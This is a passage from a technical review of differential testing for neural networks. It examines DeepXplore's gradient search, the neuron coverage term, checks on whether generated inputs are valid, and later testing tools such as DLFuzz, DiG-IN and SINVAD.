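Even without these problems, gradient ascent is a local search. It moves uphill from the current input and may reach a point where every small change lowers the objective, even though a disagreement exists elsewhere. In a later, shorter version of their paper, Pei and colleagues call this a key limitation and say that the search cannot guarantee that errors are absent.

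Matos Júnior, Cordeiro and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Adversarial Inputs Using A Black-box Differential Technique*, measured how often the search fails. They ran the released DeepXplore program without changing its code and counted the seeds for which it found a disagreement:

| Change allowed | Digits | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| Lighting | 73.2% | 36.6% |
| One rectangle covering part of the image | 83.1% | 92.7% |
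| Many small black patches | 62.4% | 7.0% |

These failures do not show that the networks agree on all inputs near those seeds. Matos Júnior and colleagues also built DAEGEN, a tool that changes one random pixel at a time and keeps the change if it increases the difference between two networks' outputs. DAEGEN succeeded on every seed in both tasks. But it may change any pixel to any brightness, while the lighting rule only lets DeepXplore make the whole image brighter or darker. The rules may therefore explain many of DeepXplore's failures, and the comparison cannot separate their effect from the gradient search's.

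The program was also much slower in these tests. It took an average of 5.6 to 7.3 seconds for digits and 8.7 to 11 seconds for driving. The original paper reported well under a second for both, using the same model of graphics processor. Matos Júnior and colleagues do not explain the difference, but their averages may include failed searches or startup time. Gao and Han's times for digits were closer to the original ones, at about a third of a second on a university computing cluster.

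In their replies to Foretellix, Pei and colleagues explained that they chose to change the lighting and cover parts of the picture because gradients can guide these changes efficiently. They said that the search could only try other changes, such as rotating a picture or replacing one model of car with another, at random.

### Steering angles

A steering network has no classes, so the term *F*ₖ(*x*)[*c*] has no direct meaning for it. Pei and colleagues tested three steering networks but did not write out a separate objective for them. The simplest adaptation is to use the steering angle in place of the probability. For two networks, the search then raises

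A(*x*) − λ₁ · B(*x*).

If positive angles mean right and negative ones left, this pushes A to the right and B to the left.

When the outputs are steering angles, λ₁ also determines whether the search can raise the objective by changing every angle equally. With two networks and a λ₁ of 1, changing both angles by the same amount leaves the objective unchanged. With a λ₁ of 2, the objective rises by 1 whenever both angles fall by 1, so the search can raise it by steering both cars further left without creating any disagreement. With three networks, the objective adds two angles and subtracts λ₁ times the third, so λ₁ has to be 2 for an equal change in all three to cancel out. Pei and colleagues tested three steering networks and used a λ₁ of 1 in their main experiments. If they put angles into the objective this way, the search could raise it just by steering all three cars further right.

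Matos Júnior and colleagues use the absolute difference between the two outputs, |*f*₁(*x*) − *f*₂(*x*)|, minus a penalty for moving far from the seed. This objective works for angles without adaptation, and the tester does not have to choose which network to push or in which direction.

The search also has to stop once two angles differ by some minimum amount, which Pei and colleagues do not state. The released program evidently requires more than a tiny difference, because with small black patches it succeeded on only 7% of driving seeds. With a tiny minimum, it would have succeeded on nearly all of them. Matos Júnior and colleagues define success as two unequal outputs and give no minimum difference. If that definition is taken literally, almost any road photograph would meet it before the search began, so their perfect score on driving is hard to interpret.

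One of their examples shows how much the missing threshold matters. Both networks steer 0.19 to the right on the original photograph, but their outputs differ by 0.21 on the altered one. Matos Júnior and colleagues give the angles in degrees, and a gap of 0.21 degrees would hardly affect a car. If the numbers are in radians, the gap is about 12 degrees and could put the car off the road.

Even a large gap between two networks' outputs does not prove that either network is wrong. Foretellix points out that driving often has no single right answer. If a car can turn either left or right, two networks that steer in opposite directions may both be correct.

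## Adding neuron coverage to the objective

The coverage term in DeepXplore's joint objective is meant to make the disagreements more varied. In Pei and colleagues' trials, it reduced the number of disagreements found, and later experiments give little reason to think it helps a search find more errors.

### What neuron coverage measures

If *N* is the set of a network's neurons, *T* is the set of test inputs, *t* is the activation threshold and out(*n*, *x*) is the output of neuron *n* on input *x*, the formula for neuron coverage is

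coverage(*T*) = |{*n* : out(*n*, *x*) > *t* for at least one *x* in *T*}| / |*N*|.

The formula in the DeepXplore paper has "for all" (∀) where this one has "for at least one". The ∀ must be a mistake, because Pei and colleagues describe their measurements in terms of "at least one input".

One of their experiments shows how much the wording matters. They took 100 pairs of images showing the same digit and 100 pairs showing different digits, and recorded which of LeNet-5's 268 neurons each image activated. An image activated about 84 neurons on average. Pairs showing the same digit had an average of 74.2 active neurons in common, and pairs showing different digits had 45.9. If a neuron counts when either image activates it, coverage is about 35% for the same digit and 45% for different digits. The printed formula counts a neuron only when both images activate it, so coverage would be 28%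 and 17%, and the more varied pair would get the lower score.

For some networks, Pei and colleagues first rescale the outputs in each layer so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. A neuron then counts as active if its output is high compared with the rest of its layer, so the neuron with the highest output in each layer passes the threshold for every input.

### The analogy with code coverage

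Code coverage is the share of a program's lines that a set of tests runs. Testers use it because a test cannot reveal a bug in a line it never runs. Pei and colleagues give the example of a program that fails only on one particular number, which random tests would almost never hit. They compare an inactive neuron to a line that has not run. A neuron with an output of zero does not influence later neurons, so a test that leaves it at zero cannot reveal a mistake that depends on it being active. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) likewise describes neuron coverage as a version of statement coverage, which counts the statements that tests execute.

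The paper's example for neural networks is a classifier that separates faces from cars. One neuron responds to noses and another to the colour red, and the network mistakes a clown with a red nose for a car. Ordinary test images would rarely activate both neurons at once, so the mistake would stay hidden. Neuron coverage would not reveal this gap, because a photograph of an ordinary face and one of a red car would together cover both neurons without testing the combination.

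Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues make a related objection in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020). If each of *n* neurons is either on or off, there are 2ⁿ possible patterns, but a search can maximize coverage with the single pattern in which all of them are on. For example, one picture containing both a vehicle and a stop sign would cover a vehicle neuron and a stop-sign neuron. The search could then leave out pictures of either object alone, since they would not increase the coverage of those neurons.

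The analogy also assumes that each neuron detects its own feature. Pei and colleagues argue that this is so, but concede that one cannot always match a neuron to a particular object or property. Harel-Canada and colleagues cite visualizations of what activates individual neurons, including one that responds to cats, foxes and cars. Activating such a neuron with a cat does not test what the network does with a car. They add that even in ordinary software, code coverage is not strongly correlated with how many faults a test suite finds.

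### DeepXplore's own evidence

Pei and colleagues first compared neuron coverage with code coverage by running ten randomly chosen inputs through each of their fifteen networks, with an activation threshold of 0.75. These inputs ran 100% of the Python code for every network but never activated more than about a third of the neurons, and only 0.3% in ResNet50. Code coverage is therefore useless for networks, since almost any input runs the same code, but the comparison does not show that activating the remaining neurons would expose errors.

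High coverage does not show that testing is complete, either. The full test set of PDF files activated every neuron in the malware detectors, although these detectors misclassify between 3.5% and 3.9% of the files. DeepXplore still found hundreds of disagreements between the detectors.

On average, DeepXplore's inputs covered 34.4% more neurons than an equal number of random test inputs and 33.2% more than an equal number of adversarial examples. Only DeepXplore, of the three methods, is designed to raise coverage, so this mainly confirms that the optimization works.

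In the most useful experiment, Pei and colleagues ran the search without the coverage term (λ₂ = 0) and then with it (λ₂ = 1). They did this three times, each time picking 2,000 MNIST images as seeds and using a threshold of 0.25.

| Run | λ₂ | Neuron coverage | Disagreements found | "Diversity" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 69.4% | 871 | 237.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 70.6% | 776 | 283.3 |
| 2 | 0 | 66.7% | 789 | 194.6 |
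| 2 | 1 | 67.8% | 680 | 253.2 |
| 3 | 0 | 68.9% | 734 | 170.8 |
| 3 | 1 | 70.2% | 658 | 182.7 |

The term raised coverage by just over one percentage point in each run, which is only about six more neurons even when counted over all 468 in the three digit classifiers. The search also found 10% to 14% fewer disagreements. Pei and colleagues consider this worthwhile because diversity rose by 7% to 30%. They argue that the number of disagreements is a poor measure of a test because a tester can produce any number of them by slightly changing an input that already causes one.

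That argument is sound, but the paper's measure of diversity does not address it. The measure is the average L1 distance (the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels) between the generated images and their seed, so it rises whenever the search changes images more, even if it changes them all in the same way. Two identical images that are both 300 from the seed score 300, while two images that are 100 from the seed in opposite directions score only 100, although they are 200 apart.

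The images in this experiment probably could not vary much. Pei and colleagues write that, apart from a gallery of examples, all their image experiments allowed only lighting changes, which add or subtract the same amount at every pixel. Two images made from one seed can then differ only in brightness. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a distance of 237.9 over 784 pixels means that the average pixel changed by 0.30, and 283.3 means 0.36. The higher "diversity" in the first run would then mean only that the search made the images somewhat brighter or darker.

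A search with two goals has to move further before it stops, which would explain both the larger changes and the smaller number of disagreements. Pei and colleagues did not group the disagreements by cause, so their results don't show whether the coverage term exposed a wider range of mistakes.

### Tests by other researchers

Other researchers soon proposed finer versions of neuron coverage, such as dividing each neuron's output range into sections and counting how many the tests reach. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argued that adversarial examples occur throughout this finely divided space, while natural images are very sparse in it. A tool that searches for errors will therefore find them with or without high coverage, and earlier papers had probably credited coverage with successes that were due to the search. DeepXplore's figures fit this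 explanation, because the disagreement terms alone produced more disagreements than the full objective did. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reached the conclusion stated in its title.

Harel-Canada and colleagues ran the largest of these early tests. They took two standard programs for making adversarial examples and added a penalty for layers in which a few neurons dominate, which spreads activity across each layer and so raises coverage. They varied its weight from 0 to 100,000 and produced 2,095 test suites of 100 images each, for eight networks that classify digits, classify small photographs or steer cars. They then checked whether suites with higher coverage fooled the networks more often, contained more natural-looking images and produced a more even spread of predicted classes.

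They computed 64 correlations between coverage and each of these three qualities. Two were strongly positive for fooling the network, one for naturalness and three for evenness, though the bar of 0.7 or more was demanding. The results don't show that coverage always does harm, but they vary too much for a tester to rely on it. For one digit classifier, the correlation between coverage and fooling the network was 0.76 with one attack program and −0.16 with the other, at the same threshold.

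Without the penalty, the attacks succeeded 65% of the time on average, compared with 53% at a weight of 1 and 35% at a weight of 100,000. Optimizing for a second goal makes the first harder to achieve, so the decline does not prove that inputs with high coverage are worse tests. But DeepXplore's objective combines the two goals in the same way, and it also found fewer disagreements with the coverage term.

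Harel-Canada and colleagues also found that pursuing coverage can make tests less varied. In the digit classifier they examined, images of an 8 tend to activate more neurons than images of other digits, so a program can raise coverage by making other digits more like an 8. They started with 30 correctly classified images of each digit and altered them until coverage was about 40% higher. The network then classified 45% of the images as 8. In a differential test, the same effect could fill the results with disagreements in which one network outputs 8.

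In these experiments, only one network was attacked at a time, so the results are only indirect evidence about searching for inputs on which networks disagree. Harel-Canada and colleagues therefore also ran the released DeepXplore program on digit recognition and driving tasks. Coverage had no strong positive correlation with any of the three qualities in those runs either.

*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) replicated a 2020 study by Yan and others. It confirmed that gradient-guided methods find more failures than coverage-guided ones, and inputs that improved coverage were no better for retraining a network. But training a network on adversarial examples from the gradient-guided methods did not repair the failures that the coverage-guided tests had found. The two kinds of search therefore seem to expose different weaknesses. This is a reason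 to run both, but it does not show that both goals belong in one objective.

### What coverage is still good for

Some researchers still defended coverage, mostly for narrower purposes. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) found that neuron-based measures and measures based on other properties of the tests complement each other, and that some of them are useful in practice. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that reports several kinds of coverage so that developers can judge whether they have tested enough. Used this way, coverage describes a finished test suite and does not interfere with the search for inputs.

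A better defence is that critics expect coverage to predict how many errors a test suite finds, when it could instead be a fair measure of the suite's thoroughness. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*, point out that a suite made up only of unusual cases may find many faults and still have low coverage, because it leaves ordinary cases untested. This argument weakens the case against reporting coverage, but it does not justify the coverage term in DeepXplore, which is there to guide a search for errors.

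Newer measures also have problems. Kim and colleagues examined NLC, a 2023 measure that uses the spread of the neurons' outputs instead of a threshold. If two tests give a neuron outputs of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, so the larger test suite gets a lower score. NLC therefore excludes any test that would lower the score, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. On ImageNet, reordering the same images changed the score by up to 10.42%.

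Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, tested several coverage measures on language models such as BERT, GPT-2 and T5. Inputs that caused errors raised coverage by only 0.32% more than inputs with random noise, so the measures were responding almost entirely to the inputs being new. Coverage tracked variety better, rising as expected with the diversity of the inputs in 26 of 33 configurations and with the range of categories in 30. Using coverage to guide input generation slightly increased the number of successful adversarial examples, by 4.56% according to the abstract and 3.35% according to the introduction.

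Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025) reviewed 89 papers in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*. Coverage-guided methods assume that testers are more likely to find errors if they explore more of a network's behaviour, but the survey still lists the connection between coverage and the goals of testing as an open problem.

### Setting λ₂ and measuring variety

A tester should start with λ₂ at 0. DeepXplore found more disagreements at that setting, and higher values slowed the search. To check whether the term helps on a particular task, the tester can run the search with and without it, using the same seeds and running time, and compare the results by a measure other than neuron coverage.

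Algorithm 1 stops when it reaches a chosen level of coverage, so a tester who drops the coverage term also needs a new stopping rule, such as a fixed amount of time or a fixed number of attempts per seed. Such a rule is better anyway, because the search can reach full coverage sooner than most testers would want to stop. Pei and colleagues reached 100% coverage of the digit classifiers in under eight seconds from nine seed images, after excluding the fully connected layers, where some neurons are very hard to activate.

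The simplest replacement for DeepXplore's diversity figure is the average distance between the generated inputs, instead of their distance from the seed. Kim and colleagues list several ways to measure it. Pixel distance is easy to compute, but a small shift of the whole image can make it large. Distance in a latent space, the compact codes that a generative model turns into images, corresponds better to changes in what an image shows. Test set diameter uses file compression, because similar files take up less space when compressed together than dissimilar ones do.

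Another approach is to divide the possible inputs into regions and count how many the tests reach. Input domain coverage does this with combinations of latent features, and Kim and colleagues report that it correlates strongly with fault detection. A simpler version groups inputs into clusters and counts those with at least one test. This can be very coarse. Kim and colleagues got 40 clusters from the test set of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, so 40 well-chosen images would give full coverage.

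These measures do not depend on the neurons of the network under test. In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl recommend using measures of this kind alongside structural ones, partly because structural coverage takes a lot of work to measure again each time developers retrain a network. Such measures are especially convenient for differential testing because the tester gets one figure for the whole set of inputs instead of a separate coverage figure for each network.

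The outputs also provide a cheap check. Harel-Canada and colleagues measured how evenly predictions are spread over *C* classes with a formula from ecology,

evenness = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ / log *C*,

where *p*ᵢ is the share of predictions that fall in class *i*. The result is 1 if all classes are equally common and 0 if every prediction is the same. A tester comparing two digit classifiers could apply this formula to the 45 possible pairs of conflicting answers. If nearly all the disagreements are between 4 and 9, the score will be close to 0, and the tester can start the next searches from images of other digits.

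## Keeping the generated inputs realistic

If a search turns a handwritten digit into a grey smear, two networks may still label it differently, but neither label can be correct. The tester therefore learns little about how the networks would perform on real digits.

Ordinary software can reject invalid inputs. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) gives the example of a square-root function, which should raise an error if it receives a negative number. A network that classifies animals has no such check, so it returns the name of an animal even for a picture of a car.

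A generated input can go wrong by leaving the task's domain, as the smear does. Riccio and Tonella call an input valid if a person who knows the task can confidently give it one of the task's labels. A valid input need not look natural, since people can still recognize a dog in a badly edited photograph. An input may also stay in the domain but change its correct label, for example if the search closes the loop of a 5 and makes it a 6.

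A search for disagreements only has to keep its inputs valid, while a tool that makes adversarial examples must also ensure that the seed's label still applies. If the tester in a search for disagreements knows the seed's label and it still applies to the generated input, they can use it to tell which network is wrong.

### DeepXplore's rules

DeepXplore restricts how each step of the search may change the input. Pei and colleagues found that the optimization could not easily handle most of these restrictions, so the program enforces them by editing the gradient before each step. The seed is a real input that already satisfies the restrictions, so the final input will too, as long as every step follows them.

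The lighting rule changes every pixel by the same amount. The program averages all the entries of the gradient, then brightens the image if the average is positive and darkens it if the average is negative. Take an image of four pixels with brightness 100, 50, 200 and 240, on a scale from 0 to 255, and suppose the gradient is

(0.004, −0.001, 0.002, −0.003).

The average is 0.0005, so the program brightens the image. With a step size of 10, the pixels become 110, 60, 210 and 250, and the objective rises by about 10 × 0.002 = 0.02. If each pixel could move by 10 in its own best direction, the objective would rise by about 0.1, five times as much. The lighting rule moves all pixels in the same direction, so those that should move the other way reduce the gain. This may be one reason Matos Júnior and colleagues found that the search often failed with this rule.

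The rule also does not stop the image from becoming meaningless. If the average stays positive, the last pixel passes 255 at the second step and the program has to cut it back. After 21 steps that all obey the rule, all four pixels are at 255 and the image is blank.

Another rule imitates an object blocking part of the camera by applying the gradient only inside a rectangle, which the program can place anywhere in the image. To imitate dirt on the lens, the program picks several small squares and averages the gradient in each. If the average is positive, it leaves the square unchanged, because dirt can only make an image darker. As Pei and colleagues describe it, this rule does not quite guarantee darkening, since a square with a negative average can still contain a few pixels with positive gradients.

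For Android apps, DeepXplore changes only features from the manifest, the file in which an app lists its components and the permissions it needs. It can add a feature if the gradient for that feature is positive, but it never removes one, because an app that loses a permission may stop working. In one example, it added permission to make phone calls. This rule probably preserves the correct answer more reliably than the image rules do, because the app's code stays the same and a malicious app should therefore still be malicious.

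The limits for PDF files come from *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* (Šrndić and Laskov, 2014), which describes attacks on PDFrate, an online malware detector. Šrndić and Laskov inserted text into a part of the file that PDF readers skip but PDFrate scans. If a file contains the keyword "obj" five times, for example, inserting it twice more raises PDFrate's count to seven without affecting how the file opens. This let them set 35 of PDFrate's features to any value and increase another 33.

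Šrndić and Laskov also warned that PDF features depend on one another. Changing the number of lower-case letters in the author's name can also change the length of the name and the size of the file. They therefore built real files and checked that the malicious code still worked. Pei and colleagues describe changing only the list of feature values. In one of their examples, "size" rises from 1 to 34 and the number of "endobj" keywords from 1 to 20. Even if each change is allowed on its own, there may be no real file with all the new values at once.

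### Scoring inputs with a generative model

Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, measured how many of the inputs generated by DeepXplore and two related tools, DLFuzz and DeepConcolic, still resemble the training data. They used a variational autoencoder (VAE), a generative model that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from the code. A VAE usually rebuilds images badly if they don't resemble its training images. They counted an input as invalid if its reconstruction probability, a measure of how well the VAE could rebuild it, fell below a threshold.

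The threshold for digits was the value that best separated the scores of MNIST images from those of clothing pictures. At that value, the VAE wrongly rejected 0.3% of the digits and wrongly accepted 1.4% of the clothing pictures.

They then generated inputs for four classifiers of MNIST digits and four classifiers of house numbers photographed in the street. On average, 42% of the inputs were invalid by this measure. For DeepXplore's digits, the invalid share was above 90% for all four networks with the single rectangle, and below 1% with the small dark patches. With the lighting rule, it was 94% for one network, 63% for another and below 1% for the other two. DeepConcolic's inputs were all invalid.

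The invalid inputs often activated at least as many neurons as the valid ones, which is another reason not to guide a search by neuron coverage.

The estimates also depend heavily on the generative model. Dola and colleagues repeated the check with PixelCNN++ instead of the VAE, and it rejected every digit that DLFuzz had produced. The VAE had rejected 36% to 46% of them for three networks and less than 1% for the fourth. Both models separated digits from clothes almost perfectly, so their results on that test don't show which one classifies altered digits correctly.

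Dola and colleagues also added the VAE's score to DeepXplore's objective:

obj(*x*) = obj₁(*x*) + λ · *p*(*x*).

Here obj₁ is DeepXplore's whole objective (including its coverage term), *p*(*x*) is the reconstruction probability, and λ is the weight on *p*(*x*). From 200 seeds, the new search found 5.6 times as many valid inputs for digits and 1.6 times as many for house numbers. But the search was guided by the same VAE used to test validity, so it is unclear whether people would also have judged more of the inputs valid.

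### Checking the automated checks against people

Riccio and Tonella recruited 220 assessors through a crowdsourcing site to label images generated by five tools, including DeepXplore. Two assessors saw each image and either picked a class or answered that the image did not belong to the domain. Riccio and Tonella left out images if the two assessors disagreed about validity. They also ran two automated checks: the method of Dola and colleagues, and SelfOracle, a VAE whose threshold depends only on the training images.

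For this study, they altered DeepXplore so that it attacked one network instead of comparing several. All the seeds for a task also came from a single class, the digit 5 or pizza. The results for DeepXplore are therefore only a rough guide to what a search for disagreements would produce:

| Images | Valid by Dola and colleagues' method | Valid by SelfOracle | Valid according to people | Share of valid images that kept the seed's label |
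|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits (100) | 35% | 35% | 81% | 92% |
| House numbers (100) | 51% | 99% | 77% | 79% |
| ImageNet photographs (20) | 100% | 100% | 90% | 94% |

The percentages for house numbers are misleadingly high because they exclude the 32 images on which the assessors disagreed. Both assessors accepted 52 of the 100 images, and 79% of 52 is about 41. A tester who used the seed's label to identify the faulty network would therefore have had clear human support for only about two in five images.

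Across all five tools, the automated checks agreed with people 78% of the time, but they agreed far less often on DeepXplore's digits. The method of Dola and colleagues agreed with people on only 10 of those 93 images. It rejected 65 of the 75 digits that people accepted and accepted all 18 that people rejected.

Riccio and Tonella attribute the wrong rejections to the background. MNIST digits always have a pure black background, so a VAE trained on them scores a digit on dark grey as unusual, even though a person can read it easily. The researchers also noticed that the lighting rule had turned some images almost completely white or black. The VAE may reconstruct nearly black images easily, which could explain some of the wrong acceptances.

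Many of the digits that Dola and colleagues counted as invalid were therefore probably readable, and their 42% figure may be too high for the tools they tested. With photographs, both checks were too lenient. They accepted every ImageNet image the tools generated, including some that people said showed no real object. ImageNet contains so many textures and shapes that a VAE trained on it can reconstruct almost any image.

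Neither check tests whether the label has changed. Sinvad, a tool that searches the codes of an image generator, produced images of house numbers. People judged 90% of them valid, but only 9% of the valid ones kept the seed's label. For this reason, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) used no automated checks in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* and relied on 364 human assessors. In one of their tests, a generator produced 95 house numbers that a network appeared to misclassify. People accepted 22 as valid, and only 4 of those still showed the original digit. The other 18 would be useless for testing one network against the seed's label, but could still be used in a differential test.

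### Choosing a check

| Check | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on distance from the seed | Almost nothing | Rejects harmless changes to the whole image; accepts small changes that alter the answer |
| Density model, such as a VAE | Training a model for each dataset and setting a threshold | Rejects readable images that look unusual; accepts meaningless images made of familiar parts |
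| Human screening | Usually two or three people per image | People disagree about unclear images or lack the expertise to judge them |

Riccio and Tonella recommend limiting the total distance from the seed, because small steps can add up to a large change. DLFuzz, which makes only slight changes, had the highest share of valid inputs in their study, at 96% or more on every dataset.

However, distance is a poor measure of whether an image still shows the same digit. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1. Brightening all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.2 moves the image a Euclidean distance of √(784 × 0.2²) = 5.6. Turning eight pixels from black to white moves it only √8, or about 2.8. The brighter digit is still easy to read, but eight white pixels might be enough to turn a 5 into a 6. Any distance limit that allows the brightening also allows the eight white pixels.

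Another weakness of density models is that one trained on CIFAR-10 can give images of house numbers a higher density than its training photographs. Dola and colleagues chose datasets of digits and house numbers for their experiments partly because density models trained on them do not have this problem.

Human screening takes less work if people check only a sample. For *DiffGAN* (2024), a differential testing tool, three experts labelled a subset of the generated images, and an image counted as valid if at least two of them accepted it. The researchers then drew 1,000 random resamples from the labelled images to estimate what share of the whole set was valid. That estimate is enough to correct a count of disagreements, but it does not show which unlabelled images are valid.

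Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025), in *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, combined automated and human checks. Their program, HiL-TV, compares each altered image with its original on 13 measures and sends only the uncertain cases to a person. They tested it on photographs of power equipment to which a generative model had added fog, rain or snow. Just over half of the altered photographs were valid. The program classified 96% of the images correctly when people labelled 19.5% of them, and 99% when people labelled 43%.

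These figures include the images that people labelled, and the experiment assumed those labels were always correct. At the 96% level, the program was therefore wrong on about 5% of the images it decided alone. On CIFAR-10 photographs, people had to label nearly half of the images to reach 96%. Some labels also require expertise. For the power equipment, ordinary assessors could spot a distorted picture, but the company's own experts had to check whether a damaged part still looked damaged after the snow was added.

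People can also check both whether a generated input is valid and whether it keeps its intended label. For *XMutant* (2025), another test generator, assessors judged whether each image showed a digit and whether it was the intended one. The researchers used ChatGPT to check altered film reviews because they considered human judgements of text subjective and inconsistent. If the models being tested are language models, a language model used to check the inputs may make the same mistakes as they do.

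### Filters and rare inputs

Generated inputs are easier to recognize if they stay close to typical ones. In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026), people accepted 11 of 25 MNIST test cases (44%) from an unrestricted generator. When the researchers kept the generator's codes closer to typical ones, the share rose to 80%, though the samples were very small.

This approach may remove the inputs most worth testing. Networks are likely to make mistakes on inputs that are rare in their training data, such as a digit on grey paper, and a strict filter rejects unusual inputs. The 65 readable digits that the VAE rejected show that this happens in practice.

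As a partial answer, Dola and colleagues suggest putting the same filter in front of the network when it is in use. If the filter rejects an input, the system reports an error and the network never processes it. The tester then only needs to test the network on inputs that pass, and can test the filter separately on a wider range. Dola and others have since written a paper on generating diverse and rare inputs, cited in a survey by Guo and colleagues.

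A filter that rejects unusual inputs before they reach the network would suit a post office, where a person can read the rejected envelopes. It would help less in a car, which still has to steer when the road looks unusual. If the system has no filter, the network will have to process rare inputs, so the tests should include them.

For differential testing, sorting the disagreements by density score is therefore safer than deleting the low-scoring ones. People can first look at the disagreements that score above a threshold, then at a random sample of those below it. If they recognize many of the images in that sample, the threshold is too strict.

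## Later search tools, with and without gradients

DeepXplore needs the weights of at least two networks and a supply of real images to start from. Later tools work without one or more of these, since a tester may not have them all. For example, a company that rents a classifier over the internet sees only its outputs, and some tasks have only one trained network. Several later tools also search the codes of an image generator instead of changing pixels, because a generated image is more likely to look real.

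### Comparing a network with itself

In *DLFuzz* (2018), Guo, Jiang and colleagues tested a single network instead of comparing two, because testers often struggle to find a second system that does the same job. Their tool slightly changes an image and compares the network's label for the changed copy with its label for the original. If the labels differ, the tool records an error.

DLFuzz uses gradient ascent, like DeepXplore. Its objective is

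Σ *c*ᵢ − *c* + λ · Σ *n*ⱼ,

where *c* is the probability of the network's original answer, the *c*ᵢ are the probabilities of the next most likely classes (four by default), and the *n*ⱼ are the outputs of neurons that the search is trying to activate. If a changed image raises neuron coverage and is still very close to the original, the program keeps it and continues from there, so one seed can yield several inputs.

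Guo and colleagues tested DLFuzz on the six networks for digits and photographs that DeepXplore had used, with 20 images for each network. On average, DLFuzz found 339% more error-inducing inputs than DeepXplore, made 90% smaller changes to the images, took 20% less time per input, and reached 2.9% higher neuron coverage.

Much of the increase in the number of inputs found comes from how the tools count them. DeepXplore moves to the next seed as soon as it finds a disagreement, so the 20 inputs it found from 20 digits were the most it could find in one pass. On one digit network, DLFuzz found 47 by continuing from images it had already changed.

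A tester with only one network must also assume that altering an input doesn't change its correct answer, as with an adversarial example. DLFuzz therefore keeps its changes too small to see. Guo and colleagues checked all 366 of the inputs it generated and found none whose content had changed.

DLFuzz also misses any mistake that the network makes on both the original and the changed image. If the network classifies a 7 as a 1 before and after the change, DLFuzz reports no error, although comparison with a second network that classified the 7 correctly would have exposed it.

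With only one network under test, the tester knows which network is at fault, but not whether its answer for the seed or for the changed input is wrong. If the answer for the seed was wrong, the change may have corrected it.

A recent tool, BayesWarp, uses the same check. Duan, Che and Yang (2026), in *Testing Neural Networks via Bayesian-Guided Exploration of Decision Landscapes*, describe its findings as violations of stability, not of correctness. BayesWarp finds the parts of an image that most influence the network's answer and changes only those. It chooses each change by Bayesian optimization, which builds a statistical estimate of the objective from the changes already tried. On the digit classifier LeNet-4, its best version changed the answer for 47% of the seeds, compared with 21% for ADAPT, an older tool guided by neuron coverage.

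BayesWarp's objective is simpler than it looks. If *o* is the probability of the original answer and *t* that of the class the search is aiming for, the objective is

λ*t* − (1 − λ)*o*, with λ = *t* / (*t* + *o*).

The weight λ, which the paper presents as adapting during the search, has no effect, because substituting it into the formula gives (*t*² − *o*²) / (*t* + *o*), which equals *t* − *o*. The tool's gains must therefore come from its other parts.

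### Guiding an image generator with gradients

*DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) compares two classifiers on images generated by Stable Diffusion instead of altering pixels directly. Stable Diffusion turns random noise into a picture by removing the noise in steps, guided by a text description. *DiG-IN* runs it in a mode where the same noise and text always produce the same picture. Applying the chain rule back through every step then gives the gradients of the classifiers' outputs, which show how to make the classifiers disagree by adjusting the noise and the numbers that represent the text.

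The search maximizes

*p*ᶠ(*y*) − *p*ᵍ(*y*),

the probability that classifier *f* assigns to class *y* minus the probability that classifier *g* assigns to it. For two networks, this is the same as DeepXplore's disagreement term with λ₁ = 1. DiG-IN needs no seed image, since it starts from random noise and the text "a photograph of a" followed by the name of the class.

Augustin and colleagues got their clearest results by comparing CLIP with ConvNeXt, a network trained on ImageNet. CLIP matches pictures with text and can classify a picture by finding the class name that fits best. The search produced waffles that CLIP classified as "waffle iron", stone bridges that it classified as "steel arch bridge", and a spoon on a wooden table that it classified as "wooden spoon". CLIP was apparently responding to parts of the class names.

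Augustin and colleagues then looked up similar real photographs in a large web collection, and CLIP made the same mistakes on them. It also classified 14% of ImageNet's validation images of viaducts as steel arch bridges. Those images have labels, so the tester can confirm that the disagreement on a generated image pointed to a real mistake by CLIP.

In another comparison, with a less clear result, the search produced pictures of empty wine glasses that ConvNeXt classified as "goblet" and a second ImageNet classifier as "red wine". Augustin and colleagues count both answers as wrong because the pictures show nothing that belongs to an ImageNet class. The pictures are invalid inputs by the definition used for other test generators, and the disagreement gives no reason to prefer either network.

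The paper gives examples but not the search's success rate, so readers cannot compare its yield with that of other tools. The search also needs a lot of computation, because the whole image-generation process does not fit in a graphics card's memory and the program has to recompute parts of it.

### Searching from seeds with only the outputs

A tester who cannot see the weights cannot compute gradients. The simplest alternative is to try many changes and keep those that bring the networks closer to disagreeing. As *DiffGAN* describes them, three tools work roughly this way, mostly to compare two versions of one network:

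- **DiffChaser** changes and recombines seed images to find differences between a network and a compressed copy.
- **DFlare** learns which kinds of change work best, and stops at the first disagreement for each seed.
- **DRfuzz** looks for inputs that an updated network gets wrong and its predecessor got right. It also learns which changes work, and filters out images that look unreal.

Adversarial examples are a poor substitute for searching directly for inputs that make networks disagree. In the DFlare study, only 18 of 10,000 adversarial images of digits made the compared networks disagree.

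*SINVAD* (Kang, Feldt and Yoo, 2020) searches the codes of a VAE instead. It encodes a seed image, makes many copies of the code with random noise added, and decodes each copy into an image. A genetic algorithm then repeatedly keeps the best codes, combines pairs of them and makes small random changes.

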